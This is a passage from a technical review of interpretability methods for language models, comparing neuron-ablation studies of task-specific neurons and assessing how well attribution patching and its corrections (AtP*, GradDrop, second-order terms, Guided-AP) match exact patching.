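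Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can't do most of the tasks. In the three reasoning domains, it got both prompts of a pair right only 3% to 9% of the time. Its lists still overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as between them, and 1.6 times as much without the language tasks. In the six large models the ratio was between 3.5 and 5.9. Han and colleagues call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker, but its standardised size was 0.37, more than half that of the weakest large model (0.68). A model that can't do most of the tasks can therefore show moderately more overlap within domains than between them, so the evidence for specialised reasoning is how much larger this difference is in the large models.

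The difference in overlap also depends on the length of the lists. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap between tasks in the same domain was 5.4 times the overlap between tasks in different domains. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times (14.1% against 10.2%). Claims that two tasks use separate neurons are therefore much weaker beyond the very highest-scoring neurons.

The legal study shows that overlap can be a poor predictor of an ablation's effect. In Gemma-3-12B, 1,310 units were on all seven of Onami and colleagues' lists of top-scoring units, or 14% of each list. Suppressing one task's list always removed these units, but it left performance on the other tasks largely intact. In Qwen3-14B, only 474 units (5.6%) were on all seven lists, but suppressing one task's list brought performance on nearly all the tasks close to zero. The ablations show that Gemma-3-12B is the more specialised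 model, even though its lists have more units in common.

### Testing one task's neurons on another

A cross-task ablation table has a row for each task whose neurons are switched off and a column for each task the model then performs. If the neurons are specialised, the large drops in performance lie on the diagonal or, for related tasks, in blocks around it. Han and colleagues filled in all 2,070 cells off the diagonal. For each cell, they set the neurons selected for one task to their values on the second prompt of the other task's pair.

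The table below shows falls in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six models. The other three are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, each with a different kind of ablation.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Same domain, patched | Other domains, patched | Qwen, same domain: patched | Mean | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language (8 tasks) | 20.4 | 0.5 | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
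| Formal reasoning (20) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 7.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Language neurons have the clearest pattern of effects. They matter for other language tasks and hardly at all for reasoning. Removing social neurons lowered accuracy on social reasoning tasks more than removing neurons from other domains did, as expected, but the difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.074$). Removing neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on these tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop from removing social neurons.

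The kind of ablation changes the size of the effect far more than its direction. Mean and zero ablation produced drops 12% to 43% as large as those from patching. Patching gives a neuron the value that goes with the wrong answer, which pushes the model towards that answer, while mean and zero ablation mostly remove information. The patching results show that these neurons help to carry the distinction between the two prompts. The results are weaker evidence that the model needs the neurons, because setting them to zero or to their mean lowered accuracy on physical and social tasks by less than 4 points.

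Patching could also miss damage to other domains, because it doesn't change neurons that have the same value on both prompts of the target pair. Zero ablation doesn't have this limitation, and it lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points on average. The top neurons of one domain are therefore unlikely to support the others.

A more serious worry is that seven of the nine physical tasks share a template, with two worked examples and then a third case to label. Neurons that match the new case to one of the examples and copy its label could be important for all seven tasks even if they play no part in physical reasoning. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, so a good test would be to compare the effect of physical neurons on those three with their effect on the other six social tasks.

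For some tasks, "physical" or "logical" may be the wrong name for the neurons the screen selects, because the swapped word changes only the question. In one physical task, the first prompt asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the second asks which is harder. A neuron that represents the fact that bricks stack better could have the same activation on both prompts and would then get a score of zero. The screen would instead select neurons that respond to "easier" and "harder". Three of the four logic tasks also change only the question, from which statement is right to which is wrong.

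#### Removing the neurons that every task shares

Some studies separate shared neurons from task-specific ones before ablation. Onami and colleagues removed from each list the units that appeared on all seven, then suppressed the rest. In all seven models, this mainly damaged that list's task. The change was large in Qwen3-8B, where suppressing a full list of 5,529 units had ruined nearly every task. Without the 316 shared units, the damage was mostly confined to one task, so a small share of the list accounted for most of the harm to the others. Li and colleagues, whose sets were much smaller, also found that once they excluded the neurons common to all four tasks, silencing the rest of a set mainly affected its own task. Amplifying helpful neurons was less specific and sometimes improved other tasks.

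This specificity depends on the cut-off. When Onami and colleagues suppressed the top 1% instead of the top 0.5%, performance on all the tasks fell to nearly zero. With the top 0.3%, some lists became specific even with the shared units left in.

The results for legal reasoning are modest. The lists for Chinese, US and Swiss law overlapped more than most in five of the seven models. In three models, suppressing the units on one legal list also tended to lower performance on the other two legal tests, though Onami and colleagues call this tendency weak. But in four models the legal lists also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics. The legal, medical and physics tests are all multiple-choice, while the mathematics and translation tests are not, so some of the shared units may help the model choose among options, whatever the subject. GPT-OSS-20B fits this explanation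 less well, because its legal lists overlapped with those for medicine and mathematics. A legal test with free answers, or a multiple-choice test on a subject far from law, would help to distinguish units used for legal reasoning from units used for choosing among options.

HONES divides its neurons more finely. Wang and colleagues listed neurons for each of four tasks on the same images (answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching captions to images), then sorted the neurons into 15 groups by which lists they were on. In LLaVA, masking the neurons found only for reading text lowered reading performance by 6.5% and changed performance on the other tasks by at most 0.6%. The result for the neurons found only for matching captions is less convincing, because masking them lowered matching performance by 2.7% but improved reading and caption writing by about as much.

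Masking shared neurons had the largest effects. Masking the neurons common to question answering and caption matching lowered question-answering performance by 10.7% in LLaVA and 26.0% in Qwen. Masking those found only for question answering lowered it by 5.9% and 14.8%, and masking an equally large random set lowered performance by at most 1.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that neurons for question answering form a hub that the other tasks also use. But their tables show the effect of masking a shared group only on the tasks that share it, so some of these groups may also matter for other tasks.

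In Qwen, masking the eight groups that make up the list for question answering one at a time causes performance drops that total 64%, but masking all eight together lowers performance by only 36.5%. Several groups must contribute to the same answers, so the drop from masking one group can't be taken as its share of the task.

A follow-up experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that the groups' effects on captioning depended partly on text in the images. All the original images contained text, and the group with the largest effect on captions was the one shared by question answering, reading and captioning. When the text was covered, that group's effect in LLaVA fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, and the effect of the group shared only by question answering and captioning rose from 5.0% to 11.0%.

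They also report that the pattern holds on other datasets. But the largest effects for the four tasks in that table (36.50, 21.00, 24.80 and 5.35%) match, to the second decimal, the effects of masking the full HONES lists in Qwen on the original data. Different neurons and different images are unlikely to give the same four numbers, so this is probably a copying error, and the check can't count as a replication until someone explains the match.

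### Which claims rest on ablation

| Claim | Evidence from overlap | Evidence from cross-task ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate neurons for language, formal and physical reasoning (Han and colleagues) | in all six models | significant in all three domains |
| Separate neurons for social reasoning (Han and colleagues) | significant | right direction, not significant |
| Task-specific units in seven models (Onami and colleagues) | used to remove shared units | in all seven models, after that removal |
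| Units for law in general (Onami and colleagues) | in five models | weak, in three models |
| Task-specific neurons in chat models from 2023 (Li and colleagues) | used to remove shared neurons | clear for silencing, less so for amplifying |
| A hub for visual question answering (Wang and colleagues) | defines the groups | only on the tasks that share a group |
| A partly shared core of hallucination neurons (Cavus and colleagues) | zero to four neurons per pair of datasets | none; the classifier does transfer between datasets |

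Researchers usually don't use ablation to test claims about where in the network a task takes place. Han and colleagues found language neurons in early layers and reasoning neurons mainly in middle and late ones. They suggest that the model parses the text first and reasons about it afterwards. That's plausible, but they based it on counts of the top-scoring neurons in each layer, and their ablations didn't compare layers.

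Onami and colleagues made such counts for seven tasks. The top-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle MLP layers in the two Gemma models and mostly in the attention queries and keys in Llama 3.1 8B, and each model kept its pattern across all the tasks. Onami and colleagues use the counts to question the idea that the important neurons sit in the middle MLP layers, and they suggest that it holds for short factual prompts but not for long reasoning problems. However, the prompts are unlikely to be the main reason, because the location changed with the model but not with the task.

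### Neurons that nobody switched off

These studies mostly test the top-ranked neurons, so they can show that those neurons matter, but rarely whether the gradient missed others that do. Han and colleagues compared each domain's neurons with the top neurons of other domains, which is a good control for specificity but leaves out neurons that scored low on every task and neurons with negative scores. Li and colleagues did test the neurons with the most negative scores, but an important neuron that the gradient missed would score near zero.

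Random sets consist almost entirely of low-ranked units, so suppressing them shows that a typical low-ranked unit has little effect, but not whether the score missed a small number of important ones. Qwen3-8B has about 1.1 million units of the kinds that Onami and colleagues scored. If the score had missed 100 important units, a random set of 5,529 would contain half of one on average, and accuracy after suppressing that set would be much the same as if the score had missed none.

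The HONES study gives indirect evidence that gradient scores miss some important neurons. Masking the neurons on the HONES list lowered LLaVA's performance on visual questions by 27.3%, while masking the same number from the gradient list lowered it by 20.8%. Either HONES found important neurons outside the gradient's top 1%, or the gradient list included some neurons whose removal helps the model and offsets part of the damage. Masking only the neurons that appear on just one of the two lists would settle which explanation is right.

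A more direct test reverses the ablation by keeping the selected neurons and switching off all the others. If the model can still do the task, the list is close to complete. If it can't, the list may lack important neurons, or the model may need many neurons that aren't specific to the task to produce any sensible text. To distinguish these cases, researchers can also keep the neurons that are important for a control task. This test doesn't require measuring every neuron separately, but it doesn't show which important neurons the gradient missed. Finding those requires direct interventions that include neurons with low gradient scores.

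## Gradient scores compared with patching in language models

Few researchers have patched both low- and high-scoring components and compared the gradient ranking with the patching ranking, because exact patching takes so much compute. Those who have report that attribution patching usually ranks heads and neurons roughly correctly, and that a few components account for much of its error.

### The first comparison, on GPT-2 small

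Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic as a quick way to decide which activations to patch. He tested it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by patching clean activations into the corrupted prompt, so he computed the gradient on the corrupted prompt. The estimates were close to the exact effects for the heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, but poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole.

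A linear estimate works best when a change is small relative to the whole stream, because of the normalisation step. One head's output is a small part of the stream, while patching the stream replaces all of it. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small works as an extension of the token embedding. A point halfway between the embeddings of two names doesn't represent any name, so the slope at one embedding poorly predicts the effect of swapping in the other.

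Nanda also defends one kind of error in the linear estimate. When patching a head triggers self-repair, the exact effect can be close to zero even though the metric changes a lot partway through the patch. He expects the linear estimate to be large in such cases, which would alert the researcher to the redundant head. However, this depends on the slope at the starting point. In the earlier example $\min(1, a+b)$, that slope is zero, so the gradient misses redundant components just as single patches do.

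The estimates for heads in the same layer add up to the estimate for patching those heads together. This doesn't hold across layers, because an early head's gradient already includes its effect on the later head, so adding the two scores would count that effect twice.

### Finding the largest effects in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, on the Pythia models, a family of research models from 2023. They used sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the components were the query, key, value and output of each head at each position, and in the other they were the neurons at each position. Much of the work used single prompt pairs:

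| Pair | Clean prompt (right answer) | Corrupted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual recall | City: Barcelona, Country: (Spain) | City: Beijing, Country: |
| IOI | When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to (Jessica) | the same, with Ashley as the giver |
| Random text | Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously (think) | also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when |

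They added two larger prompt sets, one for IOI and one for the choice between "a" and "an".

Their measure of efficiency, the cost of verified recall, also counts the compute spent on the estimates. If $C_K$ is the total number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, the summary figure is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \tfrac{1}{K}\ln (C_K/K)}{\sum_K \tfrac{1}{K}}\right).$$

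A method given the right order in advance would need only $K$ passes, so its figure would be 1. The weights $1/K$ give values of $K$ from 1 to 10 about as much total influence as values from 10 to 100.

Attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested. These included patching components in arbitrary order, patching fixed blocks of components and then looking inside the blocks with large effects, and patching random subsets. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on random text, so its success doesn't seem to depend on closely matched prompts. Finding 90% of the top components was also much easier than finding all of them, so there were few false negatives.

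### Recomputing the softmax

On the factual pair, many of the worst misses in the 12-billion-parameter model were queries and keys. Patching these often changed an attention weight by a large amount, as one would expect if saturation caused the misses. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
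2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the exact attention weights that the head would have after the patch.
4. Subtract the clean weights and multiply the difference by the gradient.

If a query patch moves the raw score for Mary from 6 to −6, as in the earlier saturation example, step 3 gives the true change in the attention weight (−0.995), while the ordinary gradient estimates it as −0.030.

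Keys are harder because each one affects the attention at its own position and at every later one. With $T$ positions, recomputing every weight for every query and every patched key takes time proportional to $T^3$. But a new key changes only one raw score per query. If the clean weight on that key is $p$ and the raw score changes by $\Delta$, the new weight is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}} ,$$

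and all the other weights change by the common factor $(1-p')/(1-p)$. The work can therefore be proportional to $T^2$, as it is in Kramár and colleagues' efficient version. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

The correction applies only to the softmax that the patched query or key enters directly. If an early head acts by changing a late head's query, the correction improves the score of that query, but the early head's own score still depends on the ordinary gradient through the late head's saturated softmax.

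### Dropping one layer's gradient at a time

Their second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. It takes each layer in turn, sets the gradient that flows back through that layer's output to zero, and estimates every component's effect again. The score is the sum of the absolute estimates divided by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. (The divisor isn't $L$ because dropping a component's own layer always gives that component an estimate of zero.)

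The component in the earlier example has a direct effect of +2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, which the gradient estimates as −2.0, so its ordinary score is zero. If the model has ten layers and the indirect effect passes entirely through layer 7, dropping layer 7 leaves an estimate of 2.0, and dropping any other layer leaves zero. The GradDrop score is therefore 2.0/9, or 0.22. This is close to the true effect of 0.2 only by coincidence, because with 33 layers the score would be 0.06. Either score is enough to move the component off the bottom of the ranking.

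GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as much compute if the passes share intermediate results. With 32 layers, that is still equivalent to about 33 forward passes. This multiplies the compute needed to find the single most important component, but adds only about 3% to the compute needed to find the top 1,000. The summary figure gives small values of $K$ a lot of weight, so GradDrop can score worse even when it finds neurons that plain attribution patching misses. Kramár and colleagues call the combination of both corrections AtP*. For attention components on the factual pair, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives.

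### A bound on what the score missed

Neither correction guarantees that the score finds everything, which is why they also run the random-subset check described earlier. For each low-ranked component, let $D$ be the difference between the average effects of subsets with and without it, and let $s$ be the standard error of that difference. To rule out a true effect of size $\theta$, they use a one-sided t-test with the statistic

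$$t = \frac{\theta - |D|}{s} .$$

With many samples, this rules out effects above $|D| + 2.33\,s$ at 99% confidence. For example, a component with $D = 0.02$ and $s = 0.01$ has a bound of 0.043. The bound for the whole remainder is the largest of these bounds. It needs no correction for the number of tests, because concluding that no component exceeds $\theta$ requires every test to succeed.

Kramár and colleagues tried this after setting aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components. On a single prompt pair, the bound levelled off fairly early at the effect of a high-effect component that the score had missed. On a prompt set with no such component, the bound kept falling as they took more samples.

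Their advice depends on the type of component and the number of prompts:

| Component | One prompt pair | Set of prompt pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of attention heads | AtP* | attribution patching with the softmax recomputed |
| Neurons | AtP* | plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers, or windows of layers | exact patching, or patching in blocks if there are too many | exact patching, or random subsets if there are too many |

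They add that researchers who can tolerate false negatives may skip the bound, and that those who can also tolerate false positives may sometimes skip verification.

These results concern only the ranking of the components. Kramár and colleagues give no evidence on how close the estimated effects were in size to the true ones.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors and tried to reduce them by adding the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$. They computed this term with two backward passes, without computing the full Hessian $H$. The first pass gives the gradient $g$, and its computation graph is kept. The second pass differentiates the scalar $g \cdot d$ with respect to the activation, holding $d$ fixed, which gives the vector $Hd$. Taking the dot product of $Hd$ with $d$ and halving it gives the second-order term. On Pythia-410M, this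 method took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

For large patches, the method splits $d$ into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error falls with $K^2$. In the saturation example, the true change is −0.995; one step gives an estimate of −0.21, and four steps give −1.04.

They tested the correction on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks included IOI, factual recall and Greater-Than, in which the model reads that a war lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The error is the average absolute difference between score and true effect for the five heads with the largest patching effects, divided by the range of true effects. An error of 50% means that the scores of these five heads are off by half of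 that range on average.

| Task and model | Plain | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **IOI:** GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| **Greater-Than:** GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
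| Pythia-410M | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.41% | 0.62% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | – |
| **Factual recall:** Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |

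On indirect object identification (IOI), five steps remove most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error. On factual recall, no version reduces the error much.

Zhang and Wang write that the one-step correction reduces this top-five error by 72–90% on attention heads, but only one of the 14 rows shows a reduction of at least 72%. In twelve of the others the reduction is between 4% and 62%, and in the last the error grows. The 72% and 90% figures appear elsewhere in the paper as median reductions over all heads and prompts. Most heads have little effect on a task, so those medians describe a typical minor head, whereas a screen is meant to find the top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error over all heads fell from 7.4% to 0.8%, while the error for the top five heads on factual recall fell only from 51.71% to 43.16%.

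Even the row that meets the claim, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful. A note to the table attributes the missing entries to Gemma's tokeniser, which splits the two-digit numbers that the task requires to be single tokens. The row's plain error of 7.41% also matches the 7.4% median over all heads, so its figures may come from the all-heads measure.

### Why errors remain on factual recall

Integrated gradients along one head's own path should converge to the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, and Zhang and Wang treat this method as the limit of achievable accuracy. But with ten steps, its error on factual recall is still between 32% and 64%, and they don't explain why.

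The five-step correction and integrated gradients approximate the same integral in different ways, and on the three factual tasks where both ran, their errors differ by at most half a percentage point. If the errors came from using too few steps, they would usually differ more. It seems more likely that both methods are close to the integral's value, and that this value isn't the effect Zhang and Wang measured by patching. The path could end at a different activation from the one the patch inserts, for instance because it covers different token positions. Alternatively, the metric may jump so suddenly along the path that both methods miss the jump.

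One extra forward pass per head, measuring the metric at the end of the path, would help to distinguish these explanations. The metric there should equal its value in the patched run. If the values differ, the path and the patch don't match; otherwise, adding steps should eventually remove the error. In the earlier result for Pythia-410M, extra steps made the error slightly larger, which fits a mismatch better.

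The choice of corrupted prompt is probably not the main reason. For both factual recall and Greater-Than, Zhang and Wang replaced the third token with a random one, which can change activations a lot. Yet the five-step error in Llama-3.1-8B is 48.69% on factual recall and 6.51% on Greater-Than. They also tried natural swaps, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, on 49 factual prompts. With these swaps, one correction step reduced the average error across all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M, but these averages don't show whether the error fell for the top heads.

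The correction may have a further problem of its own. To save compute, the paper's appendix describes finding the second-order terms of all heads at once, from a single product of the Hessian with all the displacements. For head $i$ this gives

$$d_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, d_i + \sum_{j \ne i} d_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, d_j ,$$

and the sum on the right describes interactions with other heads, which don't occur when only head $i$ changes. If the experiments on large models used this shortcut, their corrected scores don't estimate single patches. The reported costs suggest that they did. Counted per head, five correction steps and ten steps of integrated gradients both take ten backward passes per prompt, but Zhang and Wang ran the first on Llama-3.1-8B and called the second infeasible. Interactions can't explain the errors of integrated gradients, though, if those runs moved one head at a time as the paper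 describes.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the later layers cause most of the error and a component's own non-linearity causes little. This must be true for head outputs, because they enter the residual stream through a fixed matrix. For neurons, their own results suggest the opposite. When they scored neurons before the activation function, the median error was 35.2% in Pythia-410M and 35.4% in Pythia-2.8B. When they scored them after it, the error fell to 4.3% and 6.2%. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the larger error must come from the activation function.

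Their evidence for the opposite view was that the curvature of the whole network hardly correlates with the curvature of the activation function. If $z$ is a neuron's value before the activation function $f$ and $a = f(z)$ is its value afterwards, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{da}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{da^2}\, f'(z)^2 .$$

The activation function contributes the first term, which includes the gradient $dm/da$. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone. Because $dm/da$ differs so much between neurons, the correlation could be close to zero even if the first term were the only one. Omitting $dm/da$ may also explain why their "local" correction, $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\, d^2$, produced errors above 750%. In practice, it is better to score neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues had already concluded.

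Zhang and Wang also report a comparison with AtP* on the attention heads of Pythia-410M. The median error was 4.4% for plain attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the second-order correction. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, while the original drops the gradients at each layer in turn. They also scored the outputs of heads, whereas the softmax correction applies to queries and keys. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AtP* as Kramár and colleagues defined it.

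### Head L4H11

Zhang and Wang describe in detail one false negative from attribution patching on GPT-2 small with IOI prompts. Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) has the seventh-largest patching effect of the 144 heads, averaged over 50 prompts, but attribution patching ranks it 27th.

| | Effect of L4H11 | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With the second-order term | 0.404 | 12 |

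The gradient score is too small by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term recovers 0.230, or 39% of the missing amount, and the remaining 0.361 must come from higher-order terms.

For screening heads, the improvement in rank matters more than the remaining error. L4H11 was the only one of the true top 20 heads missing from the gradient's top 20. The correction brought it in, though it was still missing from the top ten. A researcher who verified the 30 highest-scoring heads would have found it without the correction. The correction hardly changed the overall order. Kendall's rank correlation with exact patching (1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.568 before and 0.567 after.

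Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, one that detects a repeated name, and suggest that this function interacts with the name swap to cause the large error. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who first worked out the IOI circuit, had classified it as a head that attends to the previous token. The diagonal attention pattern that Zhang and Wang show fits the earlier label better, so their explanation of the error is in doubt.

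### A warning score for single components

To flag such cases without patching, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|d^{\top} H d|}{2\,|g \cdot d|} .$$

They call this the reliability score, although a high value means the estimate is unreliable. L4H11 scores $0.230/0.174 = 1.32$, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. By these figures, bad estimates made up about 16% of the sample, so a flag roughly doubles the chance that an estimate is bad.

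An estimate can also be badly wrong when its reliability score $\tilde R$ is zero. When a patch moves an attention score from 0 to 6, as in the earlier example, the gradient at 0 gives an estimate three times too large, but $\tilde R$ is zero because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0. The same happens with piecewise linear functions away from their kinks.

Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components, and report that on GPT-2 small's IOI prompts this achieved 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute. But $\tilde R$ contains the second-order term, so computing it for every component already gives the one-step correction for every component. Selecting components saves compute only if the next step takes more compute than the one-step correction, as a multi-step correction or an exact patch does. Exact patching is the natural choice because it removes the error completely.

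### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

In October 2026, the same two researchers and a colleague proposed Guided-AP, which uses a few exact patches to correct the gradient scores of unpatched components (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). An exact patch measures a component's true effect and therefore the error in its gradient score. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component's error tended to recur across prompts.

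One version, which works on a single prompt, sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their gradient scores, patches a small random sample from each group, and takes the median error of the sample. It then adds this median to the score of every unpatched neuron and uses the rest of the budget to verify the highest scorers. The median suits this because a few large errors would distort a mean. With errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.116.

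Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons with 256 exact patches per layer, and compared it with using the same running time for verification alone. The average error was 17–26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower in Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative, because when they used the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

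How well verification alone works depends on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, verification had to patch the 32 highest-scoring neurons for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual recall before the summed error fell to 1% of the summed effects. Guided-AP reached that accuracy 7.9 times faster than verification on IOI, but it was slower on agreement and didn't reach that accuracy on factual recall.

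The single-prompt version does little to improve a screen, though, because it adds the same number to every unpatched score, which leaves their signed order unchanged. Two scores can switch order by absolute value only if their sum is smaller in size than twice the added number, so either both are small or they have opposite signs and similar sizes. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

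To estimate average effects across prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Researchers patch some components on a set of calibration prompts, record the average error in each component's gradient score, and add that error to the component's average gradient score on new prompts. For the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual recall, this reduced the error of the average scores by 75–79%, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Using the calibration patches directly as estimates of the average effects gave errors 5.8 to 14.9 times as large. The method saves compute only in large screens, after a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts.

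The same correction increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5 on IOI, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear gain on subject–verb agreement. They think the failure on IOI comes from biased sampling. On each calibration prompt, they patch the components with the largest gradient scores, so a head may enter the sample only on prompts where its score is unusually large. Suppose those prompts are a tenth of the total, and the head's error is −0.30 on them and +0.05 on the rest. Its average error is then +0.015, but the calibration estimates it as −0.30, so the correction makes the score much worse.

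They also tried replacing the exact calibration patches with estimates of curvature. They multiplied each displacement by a random sign, +1 or −1, so that interactions between components would average out of the estimates over many draws. The estimates helped on Qwen2.5's IOI averages, where the exact patches had made the results worse, but on factual recall they reduced the error by only 46%.

Choosing calibration patches by gradient score also limits what Guided-AP can find. On factual recall, the patches covered only 13–18% of the heads, and the others kept their uncorrected scores. A head whose gradient score is close to zero on every prompt will rarely or never receive a calibration patch, so Guided-AP can't detect that the score is wrong. Spending part of the calibration budget on randomly chosen heads would give Guided-AP a chance of finding such a head.

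## Gradient scores compared with ablation in small networks

In a small network, researchers can test every component instead of choosing which ones to patch. A transformer with 20 components needs 20 forward passes per prompt to ablate each one alone, 190 to ablate every pair and about a million to ablate every possible subset. Researchers can also retrain the network from different random weights to see whether a result comes from the task or from one training run. With a complete set of measurements, they can count a gradient score's false negatives. However, a small network trained on one task may not resemble a language model.

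### A transformer with 20 components

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of numbers. The components were the 16 heads and the four MLP blocks. Training lists had 3 to 7 numbers and test lists had 8 to 11, so the tests measured how well the network handled longer lists. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Ye used ten training runs for sorting and nine for reversing.

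The gradient score was the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a component's value and output weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye compared it with the fall in accuracy from ablating the component.

| Task | Rank correlation, mean ablation | Range over runs | Rank correlation, zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 | 0.34 |

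Ye's sorting result concerns the norm of the weight gradient, which doesn't estimate the effect of ablation. Attribution patching and gradient times activation do estimate it, but Ye tested neither, so the result doesn't establish Ye's broader conclusion that gradient attribution fails in general. In one run, Ye also compared the norm with activation patching and found a correlation of −0.445, but this too is evidence only about the norm. The sorting result matters most for pruning, which is often guided by gradient norms.

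Noise may explain part of the low correlation. All the baseline accuracies for sorting are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 lists. Each list would then change the accuracy by about one percentage point, and many components had effects of only a few points.

Ye calls a component a Hidden Hero if it ranks at least six places lower by gradient than by ablation, and a Gradient Bloat if it ranks at least six places higher. Ye describes Bloats as having negligible impact, but the definition compares only ranks, so a component that ranks first by gradient and seventh by ablation counts as a Bloat even though only six of the 20 components matter more.

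To check the labels, Ye removed the top two components of each kind in every run.

| Task | Fall in accuracy without two Heroes | Fall in accuracy without two Bloats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing | 36.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Sorting | 13.9 points | 25.4 points |

The results on reversing matched the labels. On sorting, where the gradient ranking is supposed to fail, removing the supposedly unimportant Bloats did nearly twice as much damage as removing the Heroes. Results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation for Bloats on sorting was 23.2 points), but on average, following the gradient and removing the Heroes would have been the better way to prune two components from a sorting network. The paper's abstract quotes only the 36.4-point fall, which comes from reversing, where gradient and ablation mostly agreed.

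### Removing the high-gradient components together

Ye attributes the sorting result to redundancy. Removing the Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of a run's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. In two runs, removing them together reduced accuracy from over 70% to zero.

Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the single ablations predict. That figure divides the joint fall by the average single fall, so it would be above 1 even if the components didn't interact. Ye counts 35 Bloats among the heads over the ten runs, or 3.5 per run, and that many average single falls add up to about 11 points. The joint fall is about four times as large, which is still good evidence of redundancy. One run is an exception, because its Bloats caused an average fall of 9 points singly but only 14 together, less than twice the single average.

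Redundancy explains the small effects of the single ablations but not the large gradients. In the earlier example $\min(1, a+b)$, both redundant components have a gradient of zero. A redundant component has a large gradient only if the output responds strongly to small changes in it, even though other components compensate when it is removed. Alternatively, the gradient norm may be large for reasons unrelated to ablation.

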